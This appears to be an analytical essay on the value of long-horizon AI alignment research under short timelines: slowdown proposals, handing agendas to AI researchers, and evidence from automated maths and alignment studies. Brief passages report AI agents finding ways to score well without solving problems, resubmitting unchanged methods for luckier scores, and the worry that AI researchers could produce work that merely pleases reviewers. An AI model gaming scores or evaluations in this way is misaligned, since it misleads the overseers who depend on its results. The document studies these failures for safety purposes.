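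MIRI published its agent foundations agenda in the same year and took this risk, and companies went on to build a kind of AI that its theory did not describe. Ord allowed for early research that made the field more credible, as logical induction arguably did with Open Philanthropy. But his argument for delay was strongest when the danger seemed decades away. Researchers can now experiment on systems much closer to the ones they worry about, so the same argument favours more direct research today.

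### What an extra year or two would change

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow down. He thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to advance alignment. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have helped little, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers had little to study. In the terms used for neural networks, alignment research lacked a complementary input in 2023, sufficiently capable models, and now has it.

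The benefit of a delay depends on the agenda and on how close the deadline was to begin with:

| Deadline moves from | Slow agenda | Fast agenda | New four-stage project, if workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 years | 1.6% to 3.0% | 2.3% to 4.1% | 0.1% to 0.9% |
| 5 to 7 years | 3.7% to 5.0% | 4.8% to 6.0% | 1.9% to 5.4% |
| 2 to 12 years | 1.6% to 7.9% | 2.3% to 7.8% | 0.1% to 22% |

Extending a two-year deadline to four years would nearly double the chance that the slow or fast agenda pays off in time. The staged project's chance would rise more than tenfold but stay below 1%.

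Mechanistic interpretability could make good use of a short delay because its researchers have the models they need and can run experiments quickly. Only 16 months separated DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders and Anthropic's results on the J-space. Amodei's proposed uses for the time also include interpretability and longer testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

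If today's models argue well enough for debate, two extra years could be long enough for a company to try it in training, given that RLHF came into use about three years after the first suitable models. If debate needs better models, a slowdown would delay those too, and the extra time would help only if it came after they existed. RLHF and constitutional AI are already in use, so their developers could spend the time testing whether these methods still work on more capable systems. Agent foundations would gain little from two years if it still has several stages to go.

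The measures under discussion might not gain even one year. Amodei (2026), in a follow-up essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a pause but called for speed limits, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this wait would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, but stressed that these figures were very uncertain. Anthropic had committed to try a 14-day wait, which he estimated would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it continued throughout. If the fast agenda has two years left, five more months would raise its chance of a timely payoff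 from 2.3% to 2.8%.

Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably under an agreement with China. A ten-year delay would let the slow agenda catch up with the fast one and give staged research a realistic chance. A funder who thinks such an agreement is possible has a reason to keep a few people on the early stages now, because waiting until it is signed would use up part of the delay before the work begins.

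## Deciding whether to prepare an idea for AI researchers to finish

A slow agenda might not need a long slowdown if AI systems could finish it quickly. In April 2025 Vladimir Nesov argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that this possibility is a reason to keep working on ideas that people have no hope of finishing themselves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems may soon do alignment research, at first with human help and later perhaps alone.
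2. People can direct such systems better along lines of research that people already understand well.
3. Partial progress on an agenda therefore makes later AI work on it more likely to succeed.
4. So an agenda can be worth working on even if people alone would need decades and the deadline is a few years away.

Nesov was thinking mainly of agent foundations, since interpretability could plausibly be useful soon without this kind of help. He added that if people left no unfinished agendas, they would have to rely more completely on the AI systems' judgement about what to study.

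If he is right, the funder in year ten is paying for good instructions as well as progress towards a payoff. Even if a team is no nearer to a useful result than it was five years ago, it may have learned enough to tell a capable newcomer where to start.

### Whether AI researchers need a human starting point

The evidence for the second step is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce known faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In 30 runs, the agents had to try an experienced researcher's idea first but could later drop it. In another 30, they chose their own direction and did about equally well.

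This is weak evidence about agent foundations. Every fault in the study had several public benchmarks, so the agents could try many ideas and keep whatever scored best. Both groups also began with the same survey of published research, so neither worked without human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one approach, which built on a 2023 paper. That gives Nesov some support, because the agents mostly followed published work and could not have followed an idea that existed only in a team's private notes.

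Human direction did help on another problem, training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave each of nine agents a different, loosely described direction. These agents improved faster and finished with a better result than nine agents without assigned directions, which drifted towards the same few ideas. In preliminary trials, however, giving agents specific ideas that an AI had written in advance made the results much worse, partly because many of those ideas sounded good but did not work. Good instructions may therefore name a direction and explain why it matters, but let the agents choose the steps.

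AI researchers given only a direction may not arrive at a team's own idea. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI agents' proposals with the papers people wrote that year and found that the agents reached the same topics but almost never the same approaches. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) reported that slightly more specific directions improved AI researchers' ideas in preliminary experiments. But that study tested whether AI could reconstruct human research, and an idea can differ from the human one without being worse.

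### Who would assign the work

In the comments on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that AI researchers will advance an agenda only if someone has them pursue it. He expected the leaders of AI companies, or AI systems they defer to, to make that decision. If those leaders do not respect an agenda, it will probably get no AI labour, and the human work on it will have been wasted. He advised researchers to build credibility and a theory of change that many people accept.

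John Wentworth replied that company leaders would hardly matter, because outsiders can use the best models on any agenda as long as one leading company sells access to its own. He concluded that researchers should learn to use AI well. The cost of small experiments supports his view. Wen and colleagues spent about $18,000 on five days of work by nine agents, which a small nonprofit could afford.

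Lucas Teixeira objected that companies would still control most of the computing power, and might keep more of it for their own research once AI can do that research. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their best models, for example because the models had become too useful for cyberattacks, or sell them only to large, vetted customers. He also wrote that if progress speeds up, a model 90 days behind the leaders could be far weaker than theirs.

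Who is right depends on the agenda. Agent foundations mostly needs a model that reasons well, so a public one might be enough. Interpretability researchers need access to a model's internals, and only the company that trains a commercial model can try debate in its training. Wen and colleagues moved one of their agents' best methods from small models to Anthropic's own training system, a test outsiders could not have run, and found no clear improvement. A funder should therefore find out from the team who would run the AI researchers and, if it would be a company, whether anyone there has agreed to it.

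### What people could check

If AI researchers report that they have finished the agenda, somebody still has to decide whether they are right. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating alignment research that people can check by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. In "number go up" research, a measurement, such as how often a model cheats on a task, shows whether the work succeeded. In normal science, people also have to interpret their experiments, but they can test an interpretation by checking its predictions. He thinks that people have a good record of judging such work and that much alignment research is like this.

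*Can we safely automate alignment research?* uses "conceptual research" to mean work that people can evaluate only by thinking about it, arguing and coming to a view. Its examples include philosophy, forecasts of the distant future, alignment proposals that nobody can test yet, and attempts to clarify what agency is. People have a much weaker record with this kind of work, and their disagreements tend to last. Work can take great insight and still fall outside the category. Its example is relativity, a giant conceptual breakthrough whose predictions and mathematics physicists could check.

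An agenda can move between these categories or contain several. Debate was largely conceptual in 2018, but researchers can now run experiments on it. In agent foundations, mathematicians can check the proof that a logical inductor exists, but no proof can show that the definition captures something important about real AI systems, however many correct theorems AI researchers produce.

Difficulty judging research limits handoff because developers improve AI systems by telling good work from bad. If they can't, they may train a system to produce research that pleases reviewers. People also usually have reason to think a colleague is honestly trying to get an argument right, but similar evidence about an AI system is harder to find. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the stage at which people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring that the research is safe and good. A funder can pass an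 agenda to AI systems well before that, as long as people can still check the results.

He proposes automating the checkable research first and using it to find better ways of checking the rest. Debate is one candidate for such a method, and it would have to work before people could rely on it to judge AI-written theory, so it is a poor agenda to leave for later.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more worried in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), even about AI systems that are not trying to sabotage anything. They argue that experimental work also depends on hard judgements, such as what a test on today's model implies about a more capable one. Training on human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers miss, and AI reviewers may miss the same ones. If two independent reviewers each miss 20% of mistakes, together they miss 4%, but two copies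 of one model might still miss nearly 20%. Other sciences can correct such errors later, whereas an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

Their argument is strongest against relying on AI researchers for an overall verdict that a very capable system is safe. It is much weaker against asking them for a faster version of logical induction, where a proof and a running program would show whether they had succeeded.

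### What a tenfold speed-up is worth

With five years left, the slow agenda has a 3.7% chance of paying off in time. Suppose AI makes research ten times faster in the last two of those years. If all of the work speeds up, the team gets the equivalent of 23 years of research and the chance rises to 12.8%. If a share f of the work cannot speed up, the overall speed in those two years is:

Speed = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / 10)

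| Share of work that cannot speed up | Overall speed in the last two years | Chance of a payoff within five years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 3.7% |
| Half | 1.8 | 4.8% |
| A fifth | 3.6 | 6.9% |
| A tenth | 5.3 | 8.7% |
| None | 10 | 12.8% |

When half of the work cannot speed up, even infinitely fast AI would raise the chance only to 5.0%.

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) suggests what might stay slow. Writing in March 2026, Africa expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical tasks within 6 to 12 months. He thought that turning a vague concern into a precise question might become about twice as fast, with no larger speedup for 18 months, and that choosing research directions would be automated last. He reported that for three of his team's five agendas, nobody had yet found the right precise questions. If half of the slow agenda's work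 went ten times faster and the other half twice as fast, its chance would be 6.6%. Africa also warned that a breakthrough, such as one in verifying claims about alignment, could make his forecast too cautious.

Teixeira also objected that alignment research has to speed up more than capability research. If the last two years of capability work also went ten times faster, they would take about ten weeks. The alignment team would get only five years' worth of research before the deadline, and its chance would be back at 3.7%. The funder should therefore use a deadline that already allows for AI speeding up AI development.

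A large speed-up also makes it less important for people to start early. If nobody worked on the slow agenda for three years and AI researchers then did all of it ten times faster, the chance of success would still be 11.6%. Three years of human work would add only 1.2 percentage points. If success is worth 200 times the yearly cost, that gain is worth about 2.3 years of funding, less than the three years spent. The funder could gain about as much from a ten-percentage-point increase in the chance that AI researchers take up the agenda, which might only require a clear account of the problem.

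### How much the value falls

Another participant in the discussion, Charbel-Raphaël, guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. The four-stage project is a good test of this because its early stages are useless until someone completes the later ones. The table shows the chance that a workable project of this kind gets finished. In the five-year cases, only AI researchers continue the project after the first three years.

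| Deadline and AI help | Without the next three years of human work | With them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years, all work ten times faster in the last two | 56.7% | 67.4% |
| 5 years, half of the work ten times faster in the last two | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| 30 years, no AI help | 78.7% | 84.9% |

The three years of human work add 6.2 points if the deadline is 30 years away, and 3.9 points if it is five years away and half of the work stays slow. But the second figure assumes that AI researchers are certain to take up the project and that people can trust the result. If there is a one-in-three chance that they take it up and, if they do, a one-in-two chance that people can trust what they produce, the human work adds only about 0.9 points, roughly a seventh of its value with the 30-year deadline.

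Charbel-Raphaël gave no calculation, but his guess is roughly right for an agenda like this. However, most of the fall comes from doubts about adoption and trust, and the team may be able to reduce those doubts.

He also worried that a flawed agenda would entrench bad ideas. The algorithm-designing agents in *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) were good at combining and refining known approaches but found it hard to come up with new concepts. When a review exposed a flaw, they often patched it instead of changing direction. Agents like these would benefit from human guidance, as Nesov supposed, but they could also use a lot of computing power repairing an idea that people should have dropped.

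Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since Nesov's argument is convenient for researchers whose theories are far from practical use. A funder can guard against this by asking what the team would do differently if it were preparing a handoff. A team that would change nothing is probably using the argument as an excuse.

### Which delays AI labour could shorten

AI researchers would help more with some causes of delay than with others:

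| Cause of delay | What AI researchers could do | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Too little effort | Do far more of the work | People's time to check it |
| Wrong audience | Search other fields for a use or a missing method | Little |
| No link to accepted knowledge | Try many possible links | Finding a new concept |
| Missing complementary input | Write software and prepare data | Computing power and slow experiments |
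| Resistance | Run the test that critics ask for | Persuading whoever assigns the work |
| Too little demand | Make the method cheaper | A company's decision to use it |

AI systems doing research might have found backpropagation's link to control theory within days, but they could not have removed the later wait for computing power and data.

Some alignment experiments are also slow. Chen and colleagues limited each training run to about 30 minutes, but they warn that harder failures may appear only when an AI system works for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. A commenter on Nesov's post similarly noted that data for research on ageing take decades to collect. People should therefore start now on work that needs a lot of calendar time. Jurkovic suggested delaying projects that mostly need engineering until AI makes engineering cheap.

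### What a handoff needs

The team should first state its problem precisely enough for a capable stranger to tell whether an answer addresses it. MIRI's 2014 agenda did this for the problem that led to logical induction. "Understand agency" would have been too vague. The statement should also use terms that people in neighbouring fields would search for, which the title of Werbos's thesis did not.

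The team should also list its dead ends and explain why each failed. Wen and colleagues observe that researchers usually publish only what worked, which leaves others to repeat the failures. MIRI kept most of its 2017 programme unpublished, so AI researchers working from the public record could spend a long time rediscovering why it stalled. Writing up failures takes little effort, and it helps people who continue the work even if no AI system ever does.

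Tests of success take more work to design. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and trying ideas to designing such tests. Their agents found several ways to score well without solving the problem, and the researchers had predicted none of them. Chen and colleagues found that improving a model on a single benchmark did not produce methods that worked elsewhere, so they used three to five benchmarks and kept another hidden from the agents. Agent foundations has no comparable tests, so its researchers would need to design some before handing an idea to AI researchers.

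People also need a reason to trust the result. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI researchers on problems that people solved too recently for the solutions to be in the AI's training data. They also propose an exercise in which one team has an AI hide errors in research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. The funder could adapt this by planting a serious mistake in a copy of the agenda's notes and asking the AI researchers to continue from there. If they build on the mistake without noticing, they are not ready to take over the agenda.

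## Checking whether AI research shortens lags in practice

AI systems did a good deal of research in 2025 and 2026, so a funder considering a handoff can look at their record. The time saved varied by task, and the saving was clearest when someone had already published the answer.

### Finding results that people had overlooked

Don Swanson, an information scientist, used a literature search to find a possible treatment long before language models existed. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), he compared two groups of medical papers that had almost nothing to do with each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and the other that blood flows less easily than normal in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose their blood supply in the cold. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients. His search produced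 the idea early, but doctors still needed a trial to test it. Three years later, a small trial found that fish oil helped patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but not the others.

Language models made this kind of search much easier. The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one that the site listed as open, and it pointed him to a published solution. According to Scientific American, he and Mark Sellke, an OpenAI mathematician, then used it to find published solutions to nine more and partial solutions to another 11.

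Sellke described the ten problems as "listed as open", but Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Weil's post was soon taken down. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that "open" on Bloom's site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had therefore ended the wait between somebody publishing a proof and Bloom hearing about it, rather than a wait of decades for a proof.

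Finding existing solutions is still useful. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly through literature search. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies, attributes such finds to the model's ability to search for a concept however it was worded. But a literature search can only find solutions that already exist. In September 2026, after almost a year of this work, 652 of the 1,217 problems on Bloom's site were still unsolved.

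### Solving old problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested whether AI could solve problems that had no known answer. Bloom picked the 68 that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 open Erdős problems. The set is a forward cohort because he fixed the list in August 2026, before anyone had solved any of them. Erdős died in 1996, so the problems had been around for roughly 30 years or more.

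Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Each model had to write its solutions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It got one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time.

With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more problems. Its successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. But all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, so someone who saw only the successes would underestimate the cost at least thirtyfold. The test may understate what Astra can do, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. One earlier OpenAI proof filled 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

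The pace then picked up. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality before August.

Many of the 17 solutions came from a single release. On 6 October, OpenAI announced new results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372. That would be about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of failures as well, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*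 (2026).

Not all of these results ended a long wait. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant. Some of the questions were so specific that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed them itself. If it did, nobody had been waiting for those answers, but the manuscripts would be some evidence that AI can choose questions as well as answer them.

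People had also done part of the work on some older problems. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on problems that, according to the company, had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

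### What people have checked since

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, which leaves roughly 216 of the 372 for people to check. If each took two weeks to check, one specialist would need more than eight years. OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro to produce.

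A Lean proof still needs human checking. The computer checks that the proof establishes a statement written in Lean, but a person has to make sure that this statement matches the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for OpenAI's results. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a related mismatch between the Lean proof and the accompanying paper in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's.

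Mathematicians can start using a result before they understand it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim. His work became simpler after OpenAI produced a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Nobody had finished checking the proof, and Kim did not know whether anyone understood it. If the proof is wrong, anything he built on it will need to be rechecked.

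### An old programme that AI took further

The closest thing to a successful handoff comes from mathematical physics. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but mathematicians had never proved that its equations are sound without approximations. In the 1980s Tadeusz Balaban developed techniques that might have led to a proof, but the problem stayed open for decades.

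On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a proof that builds on Balaban's techniques. A committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI said on 10 November that it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee checked whether the Lean version, about a million lines long, matched the problem. The committee's members do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof written in ordinary language, and outsiders had not yet seen it.

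Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme except that it was very complicated. He thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, most of the delay came from a lack of effort, which AI then supplied. The second half of the problem is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten knows of no similar groundwork for that half and guesses that a solution is a long way off.

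This case supports Nesov's view that partial human progress makes later AI work more likely to succeed. But it is one case, and it became known because it worked. OpenAI has not said how many other stalled programmes its models tried to finish. The problem also had an official statement, so the committee knew what would count as an answer, and few problems in agent foundations are as well specified.

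There is no well-known case of AI systems reviving an abandoned alignment idea. The best evidence from alignment concerns problems that many people are already studying.

### Alignment research with a score to improve

Chen and colleagues ran their agents in teams of five, all on Claude Opus 4.8, and gave them ten faults to reduce. Besides deception and sycophancy, these included obeying instructions hidden in a document, seeking power, inventing facts, social bias and revealing private information. The others were giving in to jailbreaks, exploiting loopholes in a task and hiding uncertainty. For each training method the agents proposed, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved on each of several tests:

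Share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which for three tests is the cube root of the product. A method that closes 50%, 40% and 20% of the gap scores 34%. A method that closes none of the gap on one test scores zero, even if it closes 60% and 50% on the other two.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour for each agent, a team cost roughly $130 for that time, plus computing for the experiments. The researchers earned $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 each.

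Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. This was a serious handicap under the scoring rules, since an idea that helped on all but one test scored zero, and a researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the idea quickly. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than their volunteers.

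The improvements carried over to a test that the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Cheating does not explain them, because a monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts and none of the 39 became a reported result. In most of the flagged attempts, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had raised that version's score on an automated audit of the ten faults to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The experiment comes close to practical use, but the audit covered only the faults the agent was trying to fix, so the result does not show that a company could replace its usual training with 60 hours of AI research.

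### Research without a score

A month earlier, the same model had done much worse on questions without a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional credit for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference. One question, about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, is closely related to alignment. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its usual inputs.

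The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix one software bug. They also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Most of the 11 colleagues who answered a question in advance had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

Both papers still failed: on a six-point scale, the authors gave the personas paper a two and the other a one. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but gave them up after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways to detect unfamiliar data and concluded that nothing inside the model would help, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap".

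The agents also made poor use of good criticism. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than changing direction. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result. Newer models may do better, since GPT-6 Astra solved Erdős problems that Sol had failed to solve. But Chen's agents and Kirgis's agents ran on the same model, so the difference in their results has more to do with the task, and perhaps the surrounding software, than with the model's general ability. Chen's agents could tell within hours whether an idea had worked, while Kirgis's agents had to judge that for themselves.

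The failures were easy to see, unlike the undetected errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results. But the reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and an agenda that few people understand may have no reviewers with that experience.

### Whether research is faster overall

In July, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this contribution does not appear in the company's 81-page report on the model. Even if the claim is right, saving several weeks on one job would shorten a payoff lag only if other work was waiting on it.

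The AI Futures Project estimates that AI now makes AI progress about 1.7 times faster. That estimate covers the whole process, but it is an inference about AI development in general. If alignment research had sped up as much, a median lag of 20 years would fall to about 12. None of these studies followed an alignment idea from its first statement to its first use, so they can't show whether the lag has shortened.

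| Part of the lag | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Finding an existing result | Much shorter in mathematics, if someone can state the problem clearly |
| Solving a precisely stated problem | Shorter for some old mathematical problems, though most attempts fail |
| Improving a measurable safety score | Probably shorter, but the human comparison was uneven |
| Building and running experiments | Agents can do most of it alone; no study here timed them against people |
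| Checking the result | Shorter where a computer can check it; otherwise the work piles up |
| Choosing a direction and recognising a dead end | Not shown to be shorter |
| Getting an alignment method into use | Not shown to be shorter |

The funder in year ten can find out where one agenda stands by copying Kirgis and colleagues' method. The team would choose a question that it has answered but not yet published, give it to AI agents for a week and grade their work. An outside critic should grade it too, because a team that wants its grant renewed has an interest in the outcome. If the agents fail, the team can check their logs to see whether they lacked a technique, a test of success or the judgement to change course, and work on that before anyone relies on a handoff.
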